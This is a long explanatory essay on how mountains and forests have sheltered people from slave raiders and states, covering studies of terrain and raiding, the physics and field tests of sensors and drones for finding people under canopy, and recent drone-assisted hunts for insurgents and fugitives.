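Slave raiders provide a clearer test of whether the refuges were hard to reach, because they wanted captives wherever they could get them. Someone seized in the hills presumably sold for about as much as someone seized on the plain. If raiders took fewer people from rough country, the most likely reason is that people there were harder to catch.

The economists Nunn and Puga, in *Ruggedness* (2012), measured this for Africa, where four slave trades carried off more than 18 million people between 1400 and 1900. To calculate ruggedness, they used a grid of points about 900 metres apart. For each point, they squared the difference in height from each of its eight neighbours, added the squares and took the square root. They then averaged the results over each country. They chose this measure because it picks up broken ground where people can hide and keep watch.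 African historians have recorded many such places, including a cave in Senegal where the Bassari hid from Fulani raiders behind a wall.

They compared 49 African countries, using earlier estimates of how many slaves each had lost. A country one standard deviation more rugged than average had slave exports 0.54 of a standard deviation lower. They measured exports on a logarithmic scale, so for a country that began at the average, this difference means about five-sixths fewer people taken from the same area of land.

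One objection is that fewer people lived in rugged places to begin with. When Nunn and Puga allowed for population density in 1400 and distance to the slave markets, the estimate fell by about a quarter but remained statistically significant. Their study still compares countries, so it cannot show that the villages on the steepest ground were the ones that escaped.

Nunn and Puga then used present-day incomes as a second check. Across 170 countries, rugged land generally goes with lower income, because it is harder to farm, build on and cross. In Africa, however, more rugged countries tend to be richer. Nunn and Puga attribute this to slave raiding, which damaged trust and government in less rugged areas. The pattern is strongest in West Africa, which the slave trades hit hardest, and absent in North Africa, which they hardly touched. Once Nunn and Puga allow for slave exports, rugged land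 has much the same effect on income in Africa as in other regions. They estimate that, by preventing slave raids, one standard deviation of ruggedness raised annual income per person in an average African country by $747 in 2000.

Terrain continued to help people resist governments after the slave trades ended. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), a study of civil wars from 1945 to 1999, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin estimated that a country about half covered in mountains had a 13.2 percent chance of a new civil war in a given decade, compared with 6.5 percent for a similar country without mountains. They attributed the difference to the shelter that mountains give rebels. Some governments may also have neglected poor mountain districts until a rebellion began there, and national figures cannot separate the two explanations.

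The kings of mainland Southeast Asia also wanted captives, so they were more like the slave raiders than Strabo's Romans. They very likely wanted the people of the hill villages too, and probably left most of them alone mainly because capturing them took too much effort. But much of that effort came from how thinly the villagers were spread. A king with a few thousand soldiers to spare could nearly always take more captives by sending them to a lowland town.

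### After 1945

Scott ends his account at about 1950 because he thinks the refuge was closing by then. He calls the process "the last great enclosure movement in Southeast Asia". Modern transport and communications had made the hills easier to reach, and governments also wanted them more than any king had. Governments were now expected to control their territory right up to the border, with neighbours and rebels on the other side. The hills also had timber, minerals, rivers to dam and land for farmers from the crowded lowlands. Vietnam moved so many lowlanders into its Central Highlands that the older inhabitants became a minority there.

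The cost of reaching Zomia fell in the same decades that its value to states rose, so we cannot tell from its closing whether high cost or low value had kept states out. The two changes also affected each other. A government that expects to earn money from a forest builds a road to it, and the road then makes it cheaper to send police, as the French roads did in Morocco.

The distinction between being unable to reach a refuge and choosing not to is weaker over long periods. In any one year, a king might not have enough mules to supply an army in a remote valley. Over fifty years, a dynasty that badly wanted the valley could cut a track, set up a garrison halfway and win over a neighbouring chief. If it did none of these things, the valley was probably not worth that much to it, even if no army it sent could have got there.

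### Peoples whom governments can find and leave alone

States today show restraint most clearly toward the peoples usually called "uncontacted", small groups, mostly in the Amazon, who avoid lasting contact with outsiders. The name is misleading, since many of their ancestors met rubber collectors, loggers or missionaries and withdrew after violence or disease. They therefore resemble the refugees in Scott's account, although they are hiding from settlers and companies at least as much as from governments.

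Governments know roughly where many isolated peoples in Amazonia live. In *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* (2014), the anthropologists Walker, Hamilton and Groth used satellite images to locate and measure five isolated villages near the Brazil-Peru border. Clearings and large houses are easy to see from above. People who move often and make only small camps are much harder to spot, so officials often rely on abandoned shelters, footprints and reports from neighbours. But states with helicopters can land soldiers beside the villages they find.

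Brazil used to seek out isolated Indigenous groups. Its agents left metal tools and other gifts in the forest to draw people into contact, and many of those who came died soon after of influenza or measles, to which they had little immunity. The government's Indigenous agency, Funai, changed its policy in 1987, and now tries to confirm where isolated groups live and keep others off their land, making contact only if the groups' lives are in danger. In Peru, disease killed about half of the Nahua people within a few years of their first lasting contact in 1984.

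North Sentinel Island is a simpler case, because neither terrain nor distance could keep India out for more than a few hours, yet India chooses to leave the islanders alone. The island covers about 60 square kilometres and lies some 50 km from Port Blair, the capital of the Andaman Islands, which has an airport and a naval base. Its inhabitants have shot arrows at helicopters and killed people who landed. The Indian government bans boats from coming within about 9 km, and it did not prosecute any islanders for killing John Allen Chau, an American missionary, in 2018.

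Part of this restraint is financial, since governing a few dozen people who have no taxable goods would bring in nothing. But the land of many Amazonian groups has valuable timber, gold or oil, and a government that considered only revenue would have opened more of it. Laws, courts, Indigenous organisations and public opinion have made that politically difficult. This protection depends on people outside the refuge, so it can weaken even if the forest doesn't change.

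It also binds only those who obey the law. In *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), the campaign group Survival International counted 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries. It found that logging threatened nearly two-thirds of them and mining about 40 percent, and warned that half could be gone within ten years if governments and companies did not act. The organisation has reason to stress the danger, and nobody can count hidden people exactly. But illegal loggers and gold miners reach these areas with chainsaws and small boats, so the terrain now keeps out little. In September 2025 a Peruvian government commission voted against creating a reserve for isolated groups at Yavari Mirim, near the Brazilian border, more than twenty years after Indigenous organisations first asked for one.

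## Can sensors find people under forest and in mountains?

The satellite images that revealed isolated villages in Amazonia showed roofs and clearings. A person who has neither is much harder to find. A sensor above a forest can detect someone only if light, heat or radio waves reach it from that person, and only if those signals differ enough from the ones coming from nearby leaves, soil and rock. Drones and computers have made it much cheaper to collect and sort images, but leaves still block these signals as much as before.

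### How much of the ground is visible?

Leaves stop visible light, body heat and most laser pulses, so cameras, thermal cameras and lidar all depend on the gaps between them. A common formula estimates the share of straight-down sight lines that reach the ground:

clear share = e<sup>−*L*/2</sup>

*L* is the total area of leaves, in square metres, above each square metre of ground. An open wood with an *L* of 2 has 37 percent of its sight lines clear. A temperate forest with an *L* of 4 has 14 percent clear, and a dense tropical forest with an *L* of 6 has 5 percent. The formula assumes that leaves face every direction equally and hang at random. Real leaves grow in clumps, so there are usually more gaps than it predicts.

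Slanting sight lines pass through more leaves. At 45 degrees, the 5 percent in the tropical forest falls to 1.4 percent, so a camera directly overhead has a much better chance of seeing someone than one looking in from the side.

### Satellites, thermal cameras and lidar

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight. The smallest detail they can separate is roughly the wavelength of the light times the satellite's height, divided by the width of its mirror. For visible light, a height of 600 km and a mirror 1.1 metres wide, this is about 30 cm, close to the pixel size of the sharpest commercial images. A person standing in the open fills only one or two such pixels and can look the same as a rock. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days with pixels 10 metres wide. Their images can show a clearing 50 metres across, but a hut is smaller than one pixel. Cloud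 can hide tropical forest for weeks, and steep valleys lie in shadow when the sun is low.

Thermal cameras work at night because they record the infrared radiation that every object gives off. Warmer objects give off more, so a body stands out well in a cold forest. On a warm day the ground may be as warm as a person's clothes, and sunlit branches can look like bodies. Fog and heavy rain also absorb some of the radiation.

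A body must also cover enough of the image. *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023), a study of searches at sea, gives three pixels by three as the minimum for an accurate thermal reading. For a camera at height *h*, with a field of view of angle *θ* spread across *n* pixels, each pixel covers this much ground:

pixel width = 2*h* tan(*θ*/2) / *n*

One drone camera that researchers have used over forest has a field of view of 51 degrees and 512 usable pixels. At 35 metres, each pixel covers 6.5 cm, so a body half a metre wide spans about eight pixels. Above about 90 metres, it spans fewer than three. A narrower lens would let the drone fly higher, but each image would cover less ground at any given height.

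Lidar can show that people built something in a forest, but not whether anyone is there today. It times the return of laser pulses, and an echo that arrives a billionth of a second later comes from 15 cm further away. Suppose an aircraft fires 16 pulses at each square metre and 5 percent reach the ground, or 0.8 per square metre. A person lying down covers perhaps 0.7 square metres and would return about half a pulse on average, too little to distinguish them from a log. A footpath 1 metre wide and 200 metres long would return 160 pulses, enough for its line to show. The banks and mounds of Mahendraparvata also showed up because they are large and had not moved for a thousand years.

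### Why radar passes through leaves

Radar sends out its own radio waves and measures the echo, so it works at night and through cloud. Objects about as large as the wavelength scatter the waves strongly. For much smaller objects, scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, uses waves about 5.5 cm long, roughly the size of a leaf. NISAR, a NASA radar satellite built with India, carries a 24 cm radar. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched its Biomass satellite on 29 April 2025 with a radar at about 70 cm. A thin twig scatters roughly seventy times less of a 70 cm wave than of a 24 cm one.

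ESA's *Biomass launch highlights* (2025) describes how the Biomass satellite's signal can pass through the forest layer to measure trunks, branches and stems, which hold most of a tree's carbon. The satellite can also map the shape of the forest floor, according to ESA's *Biomass launched to count forest carbon*. ESA opened the data to everyone in January 2026.

Long waves give coarser images, partly because of how radio frequencies are shared out. A radar can separate two objects at different distances only if the gap between them is larger than

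*c* / 2*B*

where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the width of the frequency band. International rules give satellites like Biomass a band only 6 MHz wide, so the limit is 25 metres. Military radars that track objects in space use the same frequencies, and to avoid interfering with them Biomass does not collect data over most of Europe and North America.

The published maps are coarser still, with a resolution of 200 metres according to ESA, so each cell covers four hectares. If the forest holds 200 tonnes of wood per hectare, one cell contains 800 tonnes, and a person weighing 70 kg would add less than a ten-thousandth to that. Natural variation between patches of trees is far larger. The maps would, however, show a new clearing of several hectares.

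Foliage-penetrating radar uses waves long enough to pass through leaves and small branches. From an aircraft, it can produce much finer images if it uses a wider band of frequencies. Swedish researchers have detected trucks under trees with one such radar, CARABAS, whose waves are several metres long. A person is harder to detect because they return a far weaker echo than a truck and are surrounded by trunks of similar size. Movement changes the frequency of an echo, which can help distinguish a walking person from the trees, but wind moves branches too.

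Mountains cause a different problem, because imaging radars look sideways. If the beam comes down at 35 degrees from the vertical, slopes that face away from the radar and are steeper than 55 degrees lie in shadow and return no echo. If an aircraft looks from far off, at 80 degrees from the vertical, every such slope steeper than 10 degrees is in shadow. On steep slopes that face the radar, echoes from the top and bottom arrive almost together and overlap in the image.

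| Sensor | Person | Camp | Path | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | At most a few pixels, in the open | Large roofs in the open | Wide tracks in the open | Yes, without cloud |
| Thermal camera on a drone | Yes, through gaps and against cool ground | Fires and warm shelters, through gaps | Rarely | Yes |
| Lidar from an aircraft | No | Platforms and walls | Often | Yes |
| Biomass radar | No | No | No | Only large ones |

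### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to get around the canopy by putting sensors under it. From 1968 to 1973, in Operation Igloo White, American aircraft dropped microphones and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the south. Other aircraft relayed the signals to computers in Thailand, and analysts used them to direct bombers. The sensors could detect something heavy moving along a road, which was useful against trucks, but analysts could learn little from them about who was there. American planes also sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide between 1962 and 1971, mostly over South Vietnam but partly over the trail, to strip the leaves from the trees. The bombing campaign that relied on the sensors ended on 29 March 1972 without having closed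 the trail, and North Vietnam began a large offensive with tanks the next day.

### Combining many views of the same ground

Oliver Bimber's group at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, has published the most detailed tests of finding people under trees. In its method, airborne optical sectioning (AOS), a drone takes pictures from many positions above the forest. A computer projects them onto a model of the ground and averages all the pixels that fall on the same spot. A person on the ground appears at the same spot in every picture that shows them and so stays sharp, while branches shift between pictures and blur. If the drone is 35 metres up, a branch 15 metres above the ground shifts by 75 cm in the projected image for every metre the drone flies. The averaged image looks like one taken through a lens at least several metres wide, focused on the ground.

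In a rough calculation for the temperate forest above, one picture has a 14 percent chance of a clear line to any given point, while thirty independent views have a 99 percent chance of at least one. Averaging the views weakens the signal, so a body 10 degrees warmer than the leaves would appear only 1.4 degrees warmer. But it would also reduce random variation between leaves from 3 degrees to about half a degree, so the body would still stand out. In the tropical forest, the body would appear only half a degree warmer, about the same as the remaining variation. The real gain from combining views is smaller because neighbouring views often pass through the same gap.

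*Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2020) reports the group's first test with people. Volunteers lay on the forest floor near Linz, keeping still or moving a little, as an injured person might. The drone usually took about 360 thermal pictures over a square 30 metres wide in ten minutes. The researchers had trained the detection software on people lying in a meadow. It found 53 of 57 people and raised two false alarms, for some branches and a dog. Its average precision, a score that combines missed people and false alarms, was 92.2 percent. The best score for software that examined each picture separately was 24.8 percent.

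Ten minutes is a long time to spend on so small an area. In *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests* (2021), Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber replaced the square with a single line of about 30 pictures and did all the processing on the drone, using a small low-cost computer. They made eight flights along fixed routes. On nine more, the drone chose its own route, favouring squares of ground that were close and likely to contain someone. When the software detected even a weak sign of a person, the drone flew a second line across the spot at right angles to the first.

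| Type of forest | 2020 | 2021, fixed routes | 2021, drone chose the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conifer | 23 of 23 found | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Broadleaf | 21 of 22 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Conifer and broadleaf areas in one flight | – | 11 of 12 | – |
| Mixed | 9 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 53 of 57 | 30 of 34 | 8 of 8 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 | 0 |

People were hardest to find in mixed forest, where in 2020 the software found only one of the 12 before the researchers adjusted the contrast of the images. Without the second look, and with the usual threshold for raising an alarm, the nine flights would have missed two people and produced two false alarms. Eight people is still a small sample, though. A system that found only 70 percent of people would have found all eight about one time in seventeen.

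The conditions were also favourable. The group flew between October and April so that bodies would be warmer than their surroundings, and some of the broadleaf trees had probably lost many of their leaves by then. Neither study tested a tropical forest. According to the coordinates in the two papers, three of the nine flights on which the drone chose its route were over the same stand of conifers where the group had recorded training data a year earlier. On the four fixed-route flights more than 600 metres from any training site, the group found 15 of 18 people, compared with 15 of 16 on the four nearer ones. All four distant flights were over mixed forest, so the difference may be unrelated to the training.

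The eight fixed-route flights covered about six hectares in all. The drone flew at one metre per second while taking pictures, and its battery lasted 15 to 20 minutes. One false alarm in six hectares would mean about 400 in 25 square kilometres if the rate held, but a rate based on a single false alarm could easily be several times too high or too low.

*Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) tested the same idea on computer-generated forest. Combining the views made people on the ground easier to see, but the simulation used exact camera positions and a sensor with little noise. On a real flight, wind moves the branches, and errors in the drone's recorded position blur the combined image.

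### People who move

Early versions of AOS worked only on people who stayed still. A walking person is in a different place in each picture, so averaging the pictures blurs out the person along with the leaves. Johannes Kepler University reports that the group then built a drone with ten cameras on a ten-metre boom to take all the pictures at the same time. The group later adapted the method to ordinary commercial drones by using a computer to shift the pictures to follow the movement. *Seeing through forest with drone swarms* describes a further project, with German researchers, on using several drones together.

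The group has also combined pictures from colour cameras and searched them for pixels whose colour doesn't match the surroundings. Forensic Magazine's *Drones, Live Streaming Up the Ante on Search and Rescue Missions* reports that in field experiments this raised detection from 42 percent on ordinary images to 97 percent on combined ones. The method works only if the person is wearing or carrying something of a detectable colour.

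### Do detectors work in places they have not been trained on?

Researchers usually train and test detection software on shared collections of aerial images. One of the best known, HERIDAL, comes from mountain search exercises. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) found that 66 of the 103 test images in one modified release of HERIDAL were exact copies of training images. Software can score well on such a test by recognising images it was trained on.

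The researchers removed the duplicates and tested a widely used detector, YOLO11n, at locations it had not trained on. They had set its threshold to allow one false alarm for every two images. At the new locations it found 45 percent of the people, with 0.87 false alarms per image. When a larger model running on the ground re-examined the 16 most suspicious spots in each image, the system found 54 percent. False alarms fell overall but rose at five of the 15 locations, so the researchers don't claim a reduction.

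In a separate comparison with thermal images, Venkat and Anjali's own small detector did much better on familiar ground. It found 33 percent of people when its training and test images came from the same recordings, but 12 percent when they came from different ones. This comparison was exploratory, and they had chosen some of the settings using images that later appeared in the test. Their figures are more credible because they report that the standard detector easily beat theirs, even though they work for a company that develops such systems.

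They also filmed one person with a colour camera near a trail. At 117 metres, the standard detector ranked the walking person among its 16 most suspicious spots in up to 92 percent of frames. When a person lay or sat still in earth-coloured clothes, the figure was between 0 and 7.5 percent across all heights and detectors. With so few people at one site, these figures are only a rough guide to how much movement and colour matter.

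Light matters even more to a colour camera. *AegisBench* (2026), a set of tests for search drones, notes that HERIDAL and SARD, a similar collection, contain only images taken in calm, clear and well-lit conditions. In low light, all three detector designs it covers found nobody in either collection. Real night footage from drones gave a very similar result. This limit applies only to colour images, because thermal cameras do not need light.

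### Two real searches

In 2023 drone teams spent about three weeks searching the mountains of Japan for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, explain that the tree cover was so dense that the teams began to fly below the treetops with their cameras at an angle. They kept the usual high flights, with cameras pointing straight down, for riverbeds, farmland and trails. The researchers ran two detectors on 18,759 frames from the search, including one that had found 84 percent of the people in the HERIDAL dataset. According to Venkat and Anjali's summary, neither detector produced a useful lead, and the one that had done well on HERIDAL missed members of the search team and marked bushes, rocks and branches as people.

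The second search was for the suspect in the murder of a family in the German village of Weitefeld in April 2025. Police believed the suspect had fled into a forest of about 60 square kilometres, and more than a thousand officers searched it with helicopters, drones and divers. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bimber's group and the German Aerospace Center joined the search. On 27 April, a research aircraft flying about 300 metres up took 30,454 colour images of 25 square kilometres, with each pixel covering about 4 cm of ground. The team chose a clear day and flew around noon, when the most light reached the forest floor.

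The researchers thought software could not realistically pick out objects in these images, so 160 volunteers examined 10,659 of them, covering the 10 square kilometres that mattered most to the police. The volunteers marked 405 things that looked out of place. Police checked the 238 they considered relevant, including an old, partly overgrown barrel filled with soil, but did not find the suspect. His body was found in August in an open field, about 200 metres beyond the end of the flight plan. He had died in an underground concrete pipe nearby, and heavy rain washed his body out months later. An overhead camera could not have found him in the pipe, so the failed search is weak evidence about how well cameras work through trees.

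The images are more useful for testing software, because the researchers could compare its results with what the volunteers had marked. Methods based only on colour statistics flagged at least one pixel in nearly all the marked objects, but fewer than 1 in 130 of the pixels they flagged belonged to a marked object. Neural-network methods flagged fewer pixels, but fewer than 1 in 28 of those were correct, and the methods missed more than 70 percent of the objects. The researchers used these networks without retraining them for forest, which probably lowered their scores. They also trained a newer YOLO model on the images, but it failed completely.

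These scores are far below the 97 percent that the same group reported for colour detection with AOS, but the software at Weitefeld examined each picture separately. The aircraft had photographed some spots up to 85 times from slightly different angles. Combining those pictures before searching them would be a fairer test of AOS over a large area.

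## What have drones done to mountain and forest refuges in recent conflicts?

The police at Weitefeld were searching for one man, but armies more often hunt organisations, whose members have to move food, pass on orders and meet. Since 2004 drones have helped governments weaken several armed groups in mountains and forests, though nearly always alongside informants or soldiers on the ground. Drones have been much less effective at finding people who only hide.

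| Hunt | Area | In hiding | Sensors and forces | Result | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waziristan, Pakistan, from 2004 | About 11,000 sq km | Hundreds of al-Qaida members, thousands of Taliban | Armed American drones, informants, later Pakistani troops | Groups weakened; many fighters moved to Afghanistan | Local intelligence and fast strikes, then a ground invasion |
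| PKK, northern Iraq | Mountains near a 370 km border | Several thousand | Armed Turkish drones, jets, army posts | Dissolution announced in 2025; disarmament unfinished in November 2026 | Negotiation under military pressure |
| Maoists in Bastar, India, 2024–26 | About 39,000 sq km | At most 150 armed by January 2026 | Drones, police camps, local recruits | Fewer than 40 active by the end of March 2026 | Camps, roads and surrenders |
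| Northern Shan State, Myanmar, from 2023 | Part of a state of 156,000 sq km | Tens of thousands | Jets, and drones on both sides | Army lost many towns, then regained some | Chinese pressure and conscription |
| Joseph Kony, 2011–17 | About 400,000 sq km | A few hundred, later under 100 | Surveillance aircraft, American advisers, Ugandan troops | Not caught | Radio silence and shelter from Sudan |
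| Tom Phillips, New Zealand, 2021–25 | Bush around Marokopa | One man and three children | Drones, thermal images, hidden cameras | Free for almost four years | A burglary |
| Dezi Freeman, Australia, 2025–26 | Over 40 sq km searched | One man | Drones, dogs, police, soldiers | Free for seven months | A tip-off |

Most of the figures for people in hiding are estimates by the governments that were hunting them.

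### American drones over Waziristan

Waziristan, a mountainous region of Pakistan on the Afghan border, sheltered al-Qaida and Taliban fighters who had fled Afghanistan after the American invasion of 2001. Much of it is dry and thinly wooded. The fighters lived in villages and travelled by car, which made them easier to watch than people under a forest canopy. Even so, American drones made only about ten strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2007, but more than a hundred in 2010.

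The political scientist Asfandyar Mir, in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, attributes the campaign's results to what he calls legibility and speed of exploitation. He uses "legibility" much as Scott does. American officers had to tell militants from the villagers around them, which required help from Pakistan's intelligence services, and act on leads before they went out of date. In the early years they could do neither well, and the armed groups grew.

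In a separate study, Mir and the economist Dylan Moore linked the drone programme to 9 to 13 fewer militant attacks a month in the area it covered, which had suffered about 21 a month in the year before. The damage from the strikes was too small to explain the whole drop. Militants who thought a drone might be overhead travelled less, avoided phones and grew suspicious of each other, so surveillance restricted many more people than the missiles hit.

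*The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, a 2016 study by Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi, found that terrorist attacks were fewer and less deadly after strikes between 2007 and 2011, but found no sign of a long-term effect. The economists Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter object that such studies only show a correlation, since the CIA may strike most when militants are already active or are about to become less active. They therefore used wind to estimate the effect of strikes. Drones fly less in strong winds, so wind partly determined when strikes took place. The method works if wind in the tribal areas affects later attacks only through the strikes. They estimate that drone strikes increased terrorism in Pakistan, accounting for up to 19 percent of all attacks and more than 3,000 deaths in the years they studied.

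Mir and Moore counted violence in the area where the drones operated, while Mahmood and Jetter counted it across Pakistan, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Erik Gartzke and Walsh, in *The drawbacks of drones*, argue that the strikes encouraged militants to move their operations to cities. If so, attacks could fall in the mountains and rise elsewhere, and the drones would have spoiled Waziristan as a base without reducing violence overall.

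In October 2010 al-Qaida's leader, Osama bin Laden, wrote to a deputy that he was inclined to move most of his men out of Waziristan. He recommended Kunar, an Afghan province with rougher mountains and more trees. He thought it could hide hundreds of men from aircraft but would not protect them from traitors. Bin Laden lived in a house in Abbottabad, a Pakistani garrison town, where the CIA found him in 2011 by tracing his courier.

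Ten years of drone strikes had made Waziristan dangerous for militants, but it took a ground invasion to push them out. In June 2014 the Pakistani army invaded North Waziristan with about 30,000 soldiers, and close to a million people left their homes. Many militants took refuge across the border in Afghanistan, where the Pakistani Taliban rebuilt after their Afghan allies took power in 2021.

### The PKK's tunnels

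The Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, began fighting the Turkish state in 1984 and kept its main bases in the mountains of northern Iraq. From 2016 Turkey flew its own armed drones over these mountains, and its army later built more posts on the Iraqi side. Travelling in groups or by vehicle became very risky, so the PKK moved more of its operations underground.

The PKK still had a sizeable establishment in northern Iraq's Hakurk region in November 2026. The 14 sites it vacated there on 18 November included a hospital, a tailoring workshop and two ammunition depots, according to News' *Terror group PKK vacates 14 more shelters in northern Iraqs Hakurk region* (2026). Turkey's defence ministry said it would make the caves and shelters unusable, which suggests that drones had not already done so.

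The PKK left these places because of a political decision. In October 2024 its founder, Abdullah Öcalan, who has been in a Turkish prison since 1999, responded to an initiative by Devlet Bahçeli, an ally of Turkey's president. The PKK declared a ceasefire in February 2025 and announced in May that it was ending its armed struggle. Shafaq News' *PKK* reports that in October 2026 the group said its last fighters inside Turkey had left a few days earlier. If that is true, some had stayed in Turkey through ten years of armed drone use.

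The pressure probably still mattered, because an organisation that could no longer move freely or hope to win had more reason to negotiate. Loss of outside support has since made it harder for the PKK to go back to war. Its Syrian wing joined Syria's security forces, and Daily Sabah's *Integration underway for another PKK-linked group, this time in Iraq* describes similar plans for an allied militia on Sinjar Mountain. The newspaper supports the Turkish government, but these mergers clearly came after the PKK had announced its dissolution, so they can't have caused it.

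The process was still incomplete in late November 2026. Turkey passed a law in August to reintegrate PKK members. But its measures take effect only after security agencies confirm that the group has disarmed and dissolved, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *PKK withdraws from four bases in northern Iraq*. The PKK accuses the government of stalling and wants Öcalan freed.

### Police camps in Bastar

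For decades, Maoist rebels controlled much of the interior of Bastar, a large forested region in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh. Indian forces had flown surveillance drones over the region since the early 2010s, but the Maoists still killed 22 members of the security forces in one ambush in April 2021. In 2024 the home minister, Amit Shah, set 31 March 2026 as the deadline for ending the insurgency.

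By that date the rebels' military organisation had collapsed. The Indian Express' *A deadline, encounters, surrenders* (2026) reports that about 500 Maoists, 42 members of the security forces and 119 civilians died in Bastar between 2024 and 2026. In May 2025 the security forces killed the party's general secretary, Nambala Kesava Rao, in Abujhmad, long one of its safest areas. State officials said at the deadline that fewer than 40 active Maoists remained in Chhattisgarh. These official counts come from a government that had promised success by a fixed day, and rights groups have alleged that some of the dead were unarmed villagers.

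The clearest change after 2023 was the increase in police camps. Police set up 16 camps in 2023, 30 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of March deadline, forces closing in on Bastar’s last Maoist pockets* (2026). The Indian Express counts 103 new camps since 2024, covering 8,000 square kilometres where there had been no security presence. That is one camp for every 78 square kilometres, which on an even grid would put every point within about six kilometres of a camp, an hour or two on foot. The French used posts in much the same way in the Atlas.

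Patrols set out from camps supplied by road. Many of the men on patrol belonged to the District Reserve Guard, which recruits local people who know the forest and the rebels. An officer told Hindustan Times that some senior Maoists may have surrendered in other states because they expected no mercy from the Guard.

Others surrendered for the terms on offer. *End of the Red Corridor* (Srivastava, 2026), an opinion article that praises the government, describes grants of up to 500,000 rupees for senior members, a stipend of 10,000 rupees a month for three years, and help with housing and work. Radio programmes in tribal languages carried the stories of people who had accepted. Those who surrendered could also tell the police about hideouts and supply routes, a danger the Maoists understood. Telugu360's *INDIA* (2026) reports that in February 2026 police in Odisha recovered the body of a commander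 whose associate had allegedly killed him to stop him surrendering.

Drones presumably helped patrols avoid ambushes, but the official accounts do not separate their effect from that of the camps. Drones had been flying for about a decade before the collapse, so they can't have been enough on their own. The government also used a great deal of manpower against the last few rebels. Telugu360 describes an operation by some 5,000 personnel in the Karregutta hills in February 2026. They killed five Maoists on 19 February.

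At the deadline, Bastar's police chief told Deccan Chronicle that some remote forest pockets still needed attention (*CPI (Maoist) Almost Extinct Now, Naxal movement Revival Next To Impossible*). Kaiser (2026), in *Chhattisgarh sets deadlines to review cases against surrendered Maoists*, reports that by October the home minister had given district committees dates by which to review and withdraw eligible criminal cases against Maoists who had surrendered.

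### Rebels with drones in Myanmar

In Myanmar's hills, part of the region Scott wrote about, people had drones too. After the army seized power in February 2021, new resistance forces took up arms beside ethnic armies that had fought the government for decades. On 27 October 2023, three ethnic armies attacked across northern Shan State, dropping explosives on army posts from cheap commercial drones, some of a type farmers use to spray crops. In August 2024 they completed the capture of Lashio, where the army lost a regional command headquarters for the first time.

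Myanmar's army recovered partly by copying the rebels. It bought large numbers of drones, learned to jam theirs and drafted tens of thousands of conscripts. Pressure from China probably helped the army more. China wanted its border trade restored, so it closed crossings into rebel-held districts and pressed the ethnic armies to stop fighting. In April 2025 the group that held Lashio handed the city back, though the army had not fought its way in. In October another group, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, agreed after talks in China to leave two more towns.

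By the end of 2025 the army had regained several towns on the main road to China but still did not control large parts of the hills. The ethnic armies could be pressured because they governed towns, taxed trade and bought supplies across a border. Villagers fleeing air strikes had less of this to lose, and many went into the forest, much as the Karen had in the 1990s.

### Why Joseph Kony got away

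Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group known for abducting children. In 2011 the United States sent about 100 military advisers to help African troops, mostly Ugandan, find him in an area the size of California. The United States also supplied surveillance aircraft and, from 2014, tilt-rotor aircraft that could land soldiers almost anywhere. The Americans and Ugandans gave up in 2017, after the United States had spent nearly $800 million on the effort.

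The hunt for Kony reduced his group from a few hundred fighters to fewer than 100. Many deserted after hearing recorded appeals from former comrades, which the Americans broadcast by radio and from helicopter loudspeakers. Kony adapted by splitting his followers into small bands. He also stopped using radios and satellite phones and sent messages by runner, which left aircraft little to intercept.

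Kony also spent long periods in Kafia Kingi, a disputed area under Sudanese control, where Sudanese soldiers gave him some protection. In 2013 The Resolve, an American campaign group, and its partners published satellite images of what looked like one of his camps there, recently abandoned, after defectors told them where to look. The Ugandan troops couldn't simply enter Sudanese-held territory, so even a current image might not have led to his capture. Kony was still free in November 2025, when the International Criminal Court confirmed charges against him in his absence.

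### Two fugitives

In December 2021 Tom Phillips took his three children, aged 5, 7 and 8, into the bush near Marokopa, on New Zealand's North Island. New Zealand Police's *Police release further detail about search for Phillips family* (2025) describes steep land "almost completely obscured from all angles by dense bush". Police used thermal images, motion-activated cameras and military helicopters. In April 2025 they also flew Airbus drones for 111 hours over two weeks to look for a campsite or supply route, but they found no campsite and no safe chance to intervene.

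After Phillips died, searchers found two large camps. Otago Daily Times' *'Significant public interest'* describes partly buried structures under thick vegetation and reports that the family had moved regularly between coast, farm and bush. The cover clearly worked, but the Airbus drones flew for only about a third of one percent of the time the family was missing, so the case is weak evidence of what constant surveillance would have found.

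People saw the family more than once. News Wire's *Tom Phillips inquiry finds agencies could have brought the children home sooner* (2026) reports that in May 2023 a woman gave Phillips a lift to his broken-down car, saw children there and rang the police. The police sent a unit, but diverted it to another call and closed the job the same afternoon. Pig hunters photographed Phillips and his three children in October 2024. The search ended on 8 September 2025, when police responding to a burglary killed Phillips after he shot an officer. One child had been with him, and police found the other two at a campsite later that day.

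The public inquiry found that police deliberately kept their early response low-key because they wrongly thought the children were in no danger, and that better cooperation could have brought the children back sooner. In the Otago Daily Times' *‘Complex case’*, a deputy police commissioner calls the 2023 sighting a "golden opportunity" but doubts that following it up would have changed the outcome. Phillips was armed and had children with him, so even after finding him, police would have needed a safe way to get them out. The Otago Daily Times also reported that police believed a few people had helped him at different stages.

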